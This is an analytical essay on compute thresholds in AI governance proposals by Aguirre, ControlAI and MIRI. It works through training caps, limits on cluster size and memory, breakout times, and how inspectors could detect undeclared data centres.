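|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, proof of controllability, permanent kill switch |
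| RT-4 | Over 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

GPT-4 counts as strong only in generality, so its developer would have had to report the computation used but would not have needed permission to train it. The top tier is ambiguous because it covers any model that "also" exceeds one of the caps, which may mean only models that already fall under RT-3. The main chapter, however, applies the caps to every AI model. A fast weather model with no autonomy would be illegal only under this broader reading.

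Developers of systems that are strong in all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid this stricter rule by keeping its model at least ten times below both caps, at no more than 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. Credible estimates of both figures would be enough to qualify. This would give companies a reason to stay well below the ceiling without a ban, and it might matter more to many of them than the ceiling itself.

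The system would begin in the United States, where the president would ask companies not to start any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The president could withdraw the request if other countries refused to do the same. Registration and hardware controls would follow within about a year. The United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. This agency would agree the limits with the member states and could later revise them. It could raise them if that was safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees", which nobody can yet provide for a large AI model. The essay gives no timetable for reviews and no voting rule. The initial American pause covers only training, so nothing would enforce the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s until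 the later steps were complete.

### Why limit the speed of a running system?

Aguirre's main reason is that people cannot supervise something that works much faster than they do. He asks readers to imagine running a company in which everyone else works at a hundred times their speed. Even a capable chief executive with loyal staff would soon be approving decisions without understanding them. A superintelligent system would be even harder to supervise, because its reasoning would be too complex to follow as well as too fast.

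The earlier essay's limit of 10^16 FLOP/s fits this reason well. Aguirre estimated that a system like GPT-4 needs between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, so the limit would have kept the most capable general systems at about human pace. By the same estimate, the 2025 limit would let such a system work 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a person, a gap at least a hundred times larger than the one in the chief executive example.

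The estimate is almost certainly far too high. It rests partly on a leaked figure of 560 trillion FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word) that GPT-4 produces, and on a human pace of about seven tokens a second. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the model, so if the leaked figure were right, GPT-4's training compute of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have been enough for only 12 billion tokens. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its much weaker predecessor, on 300 billion. If the true figure is a thousand times lower, GPT-4 was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, which is plausible. Producing text at human pace then takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and a system at the limit of 10^20 FLOP/s could produce as much text as 25 million people. Even a model that needed ten times as much computation per token could match 2.5 million people.

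No practical ceiling in FLOP/s can therefore keep an AI system near human pace. A system like GPT-4 working a hundred times faster than a person would need about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than half the rated speed of one H100. In practice it would need several chips, mainly because the model is too big for one chip's memory, but still far fewer than any proposal would regulate. A ceiling in FLOP/s does limit how many copies can work together and how much computation goes into each answer. Those are good reasons to have one, since millions of cooperating copies could be very hard to control, but Aguirre's analogy suggests a different reason.

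In a note to the earlier essay, Aguirre suggests requiring a minimum interval between successive steps of any system that has a large amount of computation behind it. This would be a better way to control pace because it would slow down a single fast system directly, whatever hardware it ran on. The 2025 chapter proposes to enforce the speed limit by restricting the connections between chips, "or by more sophisticated means", and does not develop the interval idea.

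### How the speed limits fit the training limits

The table gives the shortest time a single site would need to reach each training threshold. It assumes 16-bit training and 40% utilisation, so the times are a quarter longer than they would be at 50%.

| Speed of site | H100s | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 7.9 years | 790 years |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 290 days | 79 years |
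| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 2.9 days | 290 days |

Under *A Narrow Path*, a site at the ceiling would take about eight years to reach the training compute cap of 10^27 FLOP. Commercial training runs last months, and in three months such a site would reach only 3% of the cap. The site ceiling would therefore be the effective limit in nearly all cases, and the cap would matter only to someone who combined many sites, ran a hidden one above the ceiling, or was prepared to wait most of a decade. A site just too small to need a licence would likewise take eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for regulated models, so hardly anyone could train a regulated model on unlicensed hardware.

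Aguirre's numbers are closer together. A cluster just below 10^18 FLOP/s could reach 10^25 FLOP in 290 days, or about 145 days with 8-bit numbers. A developer could therefore train a model large enough to require reporting without ever needing a governor's permission. A cluster at 10^20 FLOP/s would need the same 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP. That run is long but feasible, so both limits would have some effect at this speed.

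In each plan, the ratio of training compute to speed is the same at the lower and upper thresholds, at 10^8 seconds in A Narrow Path and 10^7 seconds in Keep the Future Human. The plans might have derived their speed thresholds from a minimum training time, a method with wider uses in setting site limits. But the match could easily be a coincidence, because both plans use only powers of ten and set their upper thresholds 100 times higher than their lower ones.

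Training times matter most if somebody breaks the rules. Arms control experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to build a forbidden weapon from the facilities it is allowed to have. For a single site at the ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s, the breakout time to a model trained with 10^27 FLOP is nearly eight years, ample time for other countries to notice and respond. It shrinks in proportion to the number of sites the violator can link. With 30 sites it would be about three months. The chips of Colossus 2, distributed over 150 legal sites, could train the model in 20 days if the connections were good enough to maintain utilisation. The long breakout time therefore depends on a rule against linking sites at least as much as on the ceiling.

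Aguirre's plan would give other countries much less time to respond to a violation, because his limit of 10^20 applies to running a system and allows training sites of any size. The plan relies on the governor to stop a violator's chips from running. If somebody defeated that lock at a site like Colossus 2, the other countries would have about 20 days.

One of the hardware controls in Keep the Future Human could change this. Each chip would contain a list of the chips it may exchange data with, and could not connect to any others. If the lists never covered more than about 100,000 H100s, no cluster could exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, whether it was training a model or running one. Aguirre mentions such lists as a possible way to enforce his speed limit. If a regulator chose this method, his limit on running systems would become a limit on clusters, and the breakout time for a single cluster would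 rise to 290 days. This would be the best version of his plan for a government that takes the risk seriously.

### Objections and replies

Aguirre points out that better algorithms are the biggest threat to any fixed limit. He cites a study finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AI systems, he writes, a limit on computation would not be useful for very long. To hold capabilities constant at that rate, a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 10^25 FLOP within five years, and to about 10^19 FLOP over the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* sets as its goal. One H100 can perform 10^19 FLOP in about three hours.

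He replies that an agency could lower the limits. He also accepts that computation might eventually become largely irrelevant, so that governments would have to regulate capabilities or risks directly. But lowering a cap is harder than he suggests. Once companies sell systems that took 10^26 FLOP to train, a cap below that figure eliminates products that customers rely on. It would be easier to agree at the start on an automatic yearly reduction, which neither version of the essay proposes.

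Cheaper hardware causes a similar problem. According to the same study, the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. Aguirre puts the price of a 10^18 FLOP/s cluster at about $5 million (using the low count of B200s). If prices kept falling at that rate, the cluster would cost around $140,000 after ten years, and the rule would apply to small businesses. He concedes that limits of this kind would eventually "catch" very small clusters or even single chips, and defends the plan as a way to buy time.

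Another objection is that computation is a poor measure of danger, and Aguirre largely agrees. He calls computation a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and doubts that any cap would prevent dangerous general AI unless it was "quite low". His plan therefore adds licences and strict liability, and reserves the caps for stopping a runaway to superintelligence. This position is coherent, but it makes the limits of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s only a backstop, so most of the safety in his plan has to come from its non-numerical rules.

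Some critics will see the governor as a surveillance tool. Aguirre replies that it would receive only usage data and never the models, that outsiders could inspect its software, and that only a few large companies would face requirements. The last claim is true of chip makers but doubtful for hardware owners, because a threshold of 1,000 H100s probably covers hundreds of companies, universities and government laboratories. He also grants that state control over permissions looks like nationalising computing power, but he prefers it to a merger between governments and the leading AI companies.

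He is more confident about the economic cost. He expects companies to respond to the caps by making smaller systems better and more specialised, and notes that DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 100,000 times less computation than GPT-4. This is fairly persuasive for his own plan, under which a data centre could still serve any number of customers. A ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s on every site would cost much more, because companies would have to spread their existing chips over hundreds of small sites, even if they ran only models that everyone considers safe.

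In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI leaders Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on building new data centres in the United States. They argue that it would not directly address the risks and would still allow someone to build dangerous AI, and they want governments to prohibit superintelligence itself. Their argument also applies to a ceiling used alone, because 10,000 H100s can train a model with 10^25 FLOP in a month. Unlike a construction ban, however, the ceiling in ControlAI's own plan would affect Colossus 2. The plan also bans superintelligence and requires licences, so the ceiling does not have to prevent every dangerous system by itself.

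Both plans require more cooperation between the United States and China than currently exists. Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan. It relies on independent national regulators, and the Chinese government is unlikely to let a regulator shut down projects that the Communist Party wants. *A Narrow Path* acknowledges that nobody has a full solution and presents itself as a plan to improve on. Aguirre argues that each government should want the limits in its own interest, because a superintelligence that escaped control would take power from both. Agreement probably depends more on whether both governments come to believe this than on how high the ceilings are set.

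## Registration above 16 H100 chips in the MIRI draft agreement

The lowest limit in any draft treaty or bill is 16 H100 chips, in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI. Two standard eight-chip servers reach it. The ceiling in *A Narrow Path* is about 600 times higher, but MIRI's figure is a reporting threshold, and the draft sets no numerical maximum for a declared site.

### Covered chip clusters

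The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a group of AI chips with more total computing power than 16 H100s that meets any one of three conditions: a shared location, links between servers that add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or joint work over a network. Three servers with eight H100s each are a cluster if they are in one building, even if no cable connects them, or if they train a model together from different countries. Executive Order 14110 required both a shared datacenter and a fast network.

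The draft's examples include the building with three servers and a pod of 32 Google TPU v6e chips. Its other examples are much larger: NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and every supercomputer. At Epoch AI's ratio of about 2.5 H100s per processor, the NVIDIA rack equals about 180 H100s and a single server with eight B200 processors equals about 20, so buying either one puts the owner over the threshold.

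MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the figure of 25 gigabits per second. That speed is lower than that of the links between AI servers but higher than that of almost any internet connection outside a data centre, so people with a few chips at home should never exceed it by accident.

The condition about location is stricter and could cover a large group of consumer PCs. The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware designed for other purposes if it works well enough for AI. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the agreement, puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s therefore equal roughly 50 to 160 such PCs, which a gaming café or a university computer room could have under one roof. MIRI does not want to inspect gaming cafés, and the draft leaves the exact definition of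 an AI chip to an annex, which could exclude such hardware.

The draft is also slightly inconsistent at the threshold. A covered cluster has more than 16 H100-equivalents, but the clause that lets owners keep unmonitored chips applies to fewer than 16. Neither clause covers a pair of eight-chip H100 servers, which has exactly 16. This is easy to fix and worth fixing, because an owner would buy such a pair to stay within the limit.

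### Duties above the threshold

The agreement places the duties on governments, which would have to impose them on owners. Within 120 days after the agreement takes effect, each government must find all covered clusters in its territory, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments must update it at least every 90 days.

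Moving chips, even within a country, requires 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. A broken chip counts as working until the agency has certified its destruction, which prevents owners from writing off chips and secretly keeping them. Inspectors must be able to visit declared facilities, and the draft suggests that they should be able to reach each one within 12 hours from an airport with international flights.

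Governments also accept continuous checks on what the chips are doing. The agency could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, or rerun some of a site's computations to see whether the operator described them truthfully. If the agency cannot get enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

This goes well beyond a duty to report. A large data centre could stay where it is, in private hands, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move its chips into somebody else's building and use them remotely. In the draft's commentary, Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable because cloud customers already work that way. But many of those customers chose to use the cloud, and a university laboratory with 24 chips and sensitive medical data may have had good reasons not to. For an owner who refuses monitoring, 16 chips is in effect a ceiling, and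 Scher and colleagues describe it as a strict limit on any one unmonitored facility.

*A Narrow Path* would break up the largest sites, whereas the MIRI draft would probably make the average declared site bigger. The draft bars governments from spreading their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it lets the agency order them to consolidate further. Its drafters prefer a few big sites because these are easier to monitor and, if a government breaks the agreement, easier to disable.

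The disadvantage is that a declared site could break the agreement quickly. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run, in about 23 minutes. Inspectors at such a site need to tell almost immediately whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The agency may slow down the chips or the links between them to make the difference easier to see, and the two leading governments may limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. The draft gives no figure for the slowdown or the production limit.

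The drafters acknowledge this risk, writing that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that wanted to break out of the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could keep using today's AI models. That is a reasonable trade if the monitoring works, but it means that safety at large sites depends on the monitoring rather than on the 16-chip threshold.

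### The three limits on training

The 16-chip threshold follows largely from the draft's limits on training compute. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibits those above 10^24 FLOP. It also limits post-training, the further training of an existing model, to 10^23 FLOP. The agency can exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even when a run exceeds 10^24 FLOP.

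The draft agreement limits post-training because it would come too late to prevent many large models. By the drafters' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone could already download many of these, so no government could take them back. The draft lets people continue to use existing models but forbids large improvements to them. The 10^24 limit therefore doesn't outlaw products that companies already sell. Outlawing such products would be a serious political obstacle to lowering Aguirre's cap.

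All three limits are below the 2025 frontier. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares the 10^24 FLOP limit with two near-frontier models of the time, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. It estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. The largest training runs of the time used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the limit.

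MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing catastrophic risk, and admits that nobody knows how much compute that allows. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. But lower prediction error doesn't translate directly into an ability to do AI research or design a weapon. The laws also apply only when algorithms and data stay the same, and both are improving fast. MIRI therefore describes its limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

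MIRI argues for caution by comparing AI developers to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should brake hard because the distance is unknown. It does not think that current frontier models are dangerous in the sense that matters to the agreement, but it suspects that they may be close. It notes that AI companies say they can no longer rule out that their models could substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and that models seem to be speeding up AI research inside the companies.

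The fog argument is a good reason to stop at the frontier, but not to set the limit 500 times lower if the models already there are safe. The extra margin must rest on MIRI's other reason, that better algorithms will make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable by the time the agreement takes effect, perhaps one or two years later. At the threefold yearly gain MIRI cites, two years would account for a factor of nine. The remaining factor of about 55 is a buffer in case some research into better algorithms continues despite the agreement's ban. Some buffer is clearly sensible, but the same reasoning would support a limit of 10^25 FLOP almost as well.

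### Reasons for the number 16

Before the paper, MIRI published a draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The notes to this web draft give the reasons for choosing 16 chips, and the paper repeats them. The main reason is that training on an undeclared cluster should be too slow to be worth attempting.

At full 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gets the same times by assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which the notes call "realistic but optimistic".

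The table uses the 8-bit assumptions. For 16-bit training at the same utilisation, every time doubles.

| Undeclared cluster | 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | 10^23 FLOP (post-training limit) | 10^24 FLOP (training limit) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (2025 frontier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 10 weeks | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 64 H100s | 2 days | 18 days | 6 months | 250 years |

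As the first column shows, someone with 16 undeclared H100s could easily carry out a run that legally needs approval. MIRI accepts this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. It relies on the two-year run time in the third column, and adds that a run of such unprecedented length might be detected.

Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the limit for training a new model from scratch, but only about ten weeks to reach the limit for improving an existing one, which is ten times lower (second column). The second case is arguably more worrying, because the owner could start from a downloaded model that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Halving the cluster to eight H100s would not solve the problem, since they would still reach the lower limit in five months. Restricting cluster size therefore gives little protection against post-training, so the draft has to rely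 on its controls on research and on the difficulty of hiding such work.

Few private individuals own 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that nobody would cross the threshold by owning a few old gaming consoles. The rule would spare hobbyists, but it could affect other small owners. MIRI's Summary compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so academics would be among the first affected.

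Falling prices will weaken this reason over time, and the drafters want an agreement that could last for decades. If the price of a given computing speed fell by 30% a year, the rate Aguirre cites, 16 H100-equivalents would cost about $14,000 after ten years. Prices would probably fall more slowly under the agreement, which also restricts research into faster and more efficient AI chips. Still, the threshold, which mostly affects institutions in 2025, could affect many enthusiasts by 2040.

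The drafters did not set the threshold lower because small clusters are hard to find. MIRI concedes that even 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection gets much harder below about 10,000.

### Would 64 chips be enough?

When MIRI announced the draft, a reader on an online forum objected that 16 was too low. The reader calculated that 16 H100s, running at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, would need nearly 2,000 years to match one of the largest training runs of the time (5 × 10^26 FLOP), which is longer than any ban is likely to last. Since runs of this size had not yet caused a catastrophe, the reader argued, it would be enough if an undeclared cluster needed about 50 years to produce a model as good as those at the frontier. A cluster of about 64 H100s would take that long, assuming algorithms ten times more efficient than today's.

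The reader also remarked that a frontier training run would not fit into the memory of 16 H100s, which is true of the usual methods. Training normally takes about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter (one of the numbers a model learns). The 1,280 GB in 16 H100s therefore has room for at most 80 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion.

The drafters replied that the disagreement came mostly from the starting point. Their agreement prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, and an undeclared cluster should not be able to reach that limit in a reasonable time. They also suggested assuming that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, in which case 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, and some companies would be willing to wait that long.

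The reply is convincing on its own terms. If a run of 10^24 FLOP is dangerous enough to prohibit, 64 undeclared chips are too many. The reader's allowance for better algorithms is also much too small to last 50 years, because algorithms that improved threefold each year would use it up in about two years.

But the reply also shows how much the 16-chip threshold depends on the training limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the agreement prohibited only runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP and kept the drafters' standard that an undeclared cluster should need two years to reach the limit, the threshold for declaring a cluster would be about 8,000 H100s. Anyone who thinks the training limit is 500 times too strict should think the same of the cluster threshold, and the case for the training limit is less certain than the case for the cluster threshold.

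### From eight chips to a memory test

MIRI's threshold has changed much less than Aguirre's limit on speed, which rose ten-thousandfold between two versions of his essay. A footnote in the web draft of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes 16 H100s as twice the limit that the book had called clearly safe, so the book's limit was eight. The footnote calls the higher number "likely still safe for some time yet" and leaves later adjustments to the treaty's procedures. The notes also say that the authorities might have to return to eight.

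Scher and colleagues released their paper on 18 November 2025. It kept the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, the three conditions for a cluster and the limits on training, but reorganised the institutions around a council that initially consists of the United States and China.

The most important change to the definition came in April 2026. Until then, the definition measured a cluster only by its speed. MIRI had become concerned that someone could train a model over the internet on thousands of chips split into small groups, each below the threshold. The draft already prohibited this, because it counted chips that work together as one cluster wherever they were. But inspectors who found one group would have had trouble proving that it was part of a larger cluster if its owner denied it.

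MIRI therefore added a limit on memory. A group of chips now also counts as a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips), the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates from simulations that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and multiplies the number of separate groups needed by five. Each additional group increases the chance of detection, because a technician there could reveal the project or an inspector could visit.

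The new memory test leaves the limit for H100s unchanged but makes it much lower for chips with a lot of memory for their speed. NVIDIA's H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so the number an owner can keep undeclared drops from 16 to nine. For the H20, a slower chip with 96 GB that NVIDIA designed for export to China, the number drops from about 107 to 13.

The draft refers to "accelerator memory greater than 16 H100-equivalents", but it defines an H100-equivalent purely as a unit of speed. The meaning becomes clear only in a later sentence, which gives the figure of 1,280 GB. A treaty should state the speed and memory limits separately.

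Shorter accounts of the agreement don't reflect this change. MIRI's Summary, from 2026, gives the threshold as 16 H100-equivalents and doesn't mention memory. The same is true of the main text of the version that Scher and colleagues published in conference proceedings in July 2026, which refers readers to the full paper for the treaty's wording. A government official who read only these accounts would get the rule for the H20 wrong.

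### Naval and nuclear precedents

Each article of the draft comes with examples from earlier treaties. The drafters write that a precedent shows that governments can put a measure into effect, but not that the measure will work.

The MIRI paper cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. The paper argues that a number prevents disputes over how to interpret a vaguer rule, but the parties can still dispute whether someone has broken it. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from distant earthquake sensors, and during the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better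 ways to measure explosions. Earthquake sensors cannot detect AI training runs, so they could not be used to verify a limit on AI training.

The precedent for limits below the existing maximum is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which restricted the total displacement of battleships and other capital ships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of them. START I, the 1991 American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required each side to give up more than 4,000 warheads. Both treaties are good evidence against the claim that governments never agree to give up weapons they already have. They are less similar to the MIRI draft than they look, because the draft would keep existing larger models in use while forbidding new ones above a certain size.

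The naval treaty did not limit the number of cruisers but capped each at 10,000 tons, and the major navies responded by building many cruisers of almost exactly that size. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would give chip owners the same incentive to stay just below it, and sellers would soon offer servers that did so. Those servers would be harmless if the buyers were hobbyists and laboratories, but their sale would also help conceal anyone collecting small clusters for a larger purpose.

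The drafters draw on the same treaties for the register. The naval powers listed their capital ships with their tonnage. Under START I, the parties exchanged the coordinates of nuclear sites and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. These numbers are manageable, but clusters of more than 16 H100s almost certainly number in the thousands, which is probably the best practical argument for moving the small ones into shared buildings.

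*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a staged alternative. Governments would declare and consolidate all data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. The notes compare this to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The drawback, according to the notes, is that a government would have more time to hide its smaller clusters. But the draft already gives governments 120 days, so starting with the largest sites would lose little if the schedule finished by the same date.

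### Changing the threshold

The drafters call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them. Once the agreement is in force, the Coalition Technical Body can propose a new threshold without a formal amendment. Each member of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can veto the change.

If waiting would create a security risk, the agency's head, the Director-General, can immediately change the size threshold for covered clusters, the limits on training or the boundaries of the restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The Director-General could, for example, lower the threshold after the discovery of a much more efficient way to train models.

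This emergency power would work better for the limits on training than for the 16-chip threshold. A laboratory can stop a training run on the day it receives an order, but a government needs time to find every cluster of nine to 16 chips in its territory. The draft allows 120 days for the same task when the agreement begins. If the newly covered clusters had the same deadline, the emergency order would expire 90 days before anyone had to comply. The council would therefore have to approve the cut within the first month for it to have much effect, and either government could prevent that by doing nothing.

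## Thresholds set by what inspectors can find

MIRI set its threshold mainly by training time. Other researchers instead ask how large a site must be for another government's inspectors to be able to check on it. Their figures range from a few thousand chips to hundreds of thousands.

### Thousands of chips, or hundreds of thousands

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, defines a cluster as "large-scale" if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end AI chips. The chips can be in many places as long as one organisation controls them. A computation is large-scale if it would take thousands of these chips several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 50% utilisation would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

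Baker and colleagues add that it may be practical to check only at a much higher level, such as hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier developers were already near that scale in early 2025. In three months, 200,000 H100s could perform nearly 8 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest training runs of 2025. A threshold in the hundreds of thousands would therefore cover only the few developers at the frontier, while one in the thousands would also cover anyone repeating GPT-4's training run. They leave the exact number to policymakers, who could update it over time.

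They argue that a much lower threshold would bring inspectors to small clusters and even to consumer hardware. It would also require more precise checks, because inspectors usually work from random samples and approximations and may not be able to tell a small violation from statistical noise. For example, if the power meters at a site with 100,000 chips were accurate to 2%, the operator could misuse 2,000 chips without the readings showing it. A much higher threshold might miss future models that are close to the frontier and threaten national security.

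Baker and colleagues avoid defining the threshold in terms of today's chips because industrial hardware may later become consumer hardware. "Thousands of high-end chips" will therefore mean more computing power each year. They accept this because they doubt that any agreement could block a given capability forever, and they want to monitor the newest models for long enough to prepare defences. They also admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale, which their threshold would not catch.

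Two of their recommendations would affect any numerical limit. They suggest setting the threshold for each check at about half the overall one, because a cheat could otherwise combine a small hidden cluster with a little misuse of declared chips and stay below the threshold on both checks. They also point out that a cheat will choose the check it is most likely to pass, so excellent monitoring of declared sites does little good if a government can easily hide an undeclared one.

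To find violations, Baker and colleagues would rely on security features in the chips, devices attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Their approach does not depend on whether a building is visible from above, and they mention satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

### Excluding sites that are too small

To show that nobody is carrying out a prohibited training run, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would first rule out all the computing that could not support one. (Scher is also the first author of the MIRI draft.) Inspectors would confirm the number and type of chips at a site and leave it alone if the chips were too few or unsuitable. This would save money and spare owners who pose almost no risk.

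Scher and Thiergart conclude that nobody can yet say whether the threshold should be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough if technology develops favourably, but they think it more likely that governments will have to monitor far more.

Distributed training, in which distant sites work on one model, is the main reason. A prohibited run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 data centres with 5,000 each. If splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, that might deter a company but not a government determined to cheat. Each site would need about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could probably hide each one. It would not need the public grid. The United States Navy, for example, has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

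They also suggest a way to prevent large training runs at a large site without shrinking it. The operator would divide the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and outside links too slow for joint training. The pods could still run finished models for customers. A pod of 128 H100s would need about six months to perform 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation, which would give inspectors time to notice even under MIRI's strict training limit.

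### The signs at 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection changes as sites get smaller. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, keeping new chips out of unmonitored ones, and finding hidden sites that already exist. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as thresholds come down. Inspectors who know where a chip is can monitor it as well in a small building as in a large one, although covering more buildings costs more.

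An AI data centre stands out from above because of its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten concentrate on cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat and normally needs large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which evaporate water to remove heat. Operators rarely install such equipment below 5 to 10 MW because it is uneconomic. The site's computing hall fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small hall is conspicuous.

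At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the operator can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or on a concrete pad, the same as those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units, and nothing on the outside distinguishes it.

| H100-equivalents | IT power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common | Data centres above this power |
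|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large commercial buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts in the last column come from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim (2023). They were 70% confident that the number of data centres above 10 MW lay between 335 and 1,325, but thought this range was probably too low because their data missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. Inspectors could manage visits to even a few thousand sites, but not to tens of thousands.

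Electricity records are another clue, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings do not. But aluminium smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The American government has identified 137 such mines, with an average capacity of 75 MW. A steady load of 10 MW therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't show that the site is used for AI. At 0.1 MW, there are millions of similar customers in the United States alone. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends infrared imaging and energy monitoring for finding secret data centres, but warns that smaller violations may require more precise energy measurements.

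The evidence on cooling towers compares data centres with commercial buildings but not with factories, where heavy cooling equipment is much less surprising. This gap matters for a treaty because a government that wanted to hide 10,000 chips would presumably choose a factory.

### A classifier with four misses

Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10 MW boundary from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It detected every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

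Four misses are weak evidence for a boundary. The sample evidently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the results would look the same whether the classifier began to fail at 4 MW or at 9. On the common scale, the boundary could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis. They say the analysis shows that detection is possible at 10,000, not that smaller sites are undetectable. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

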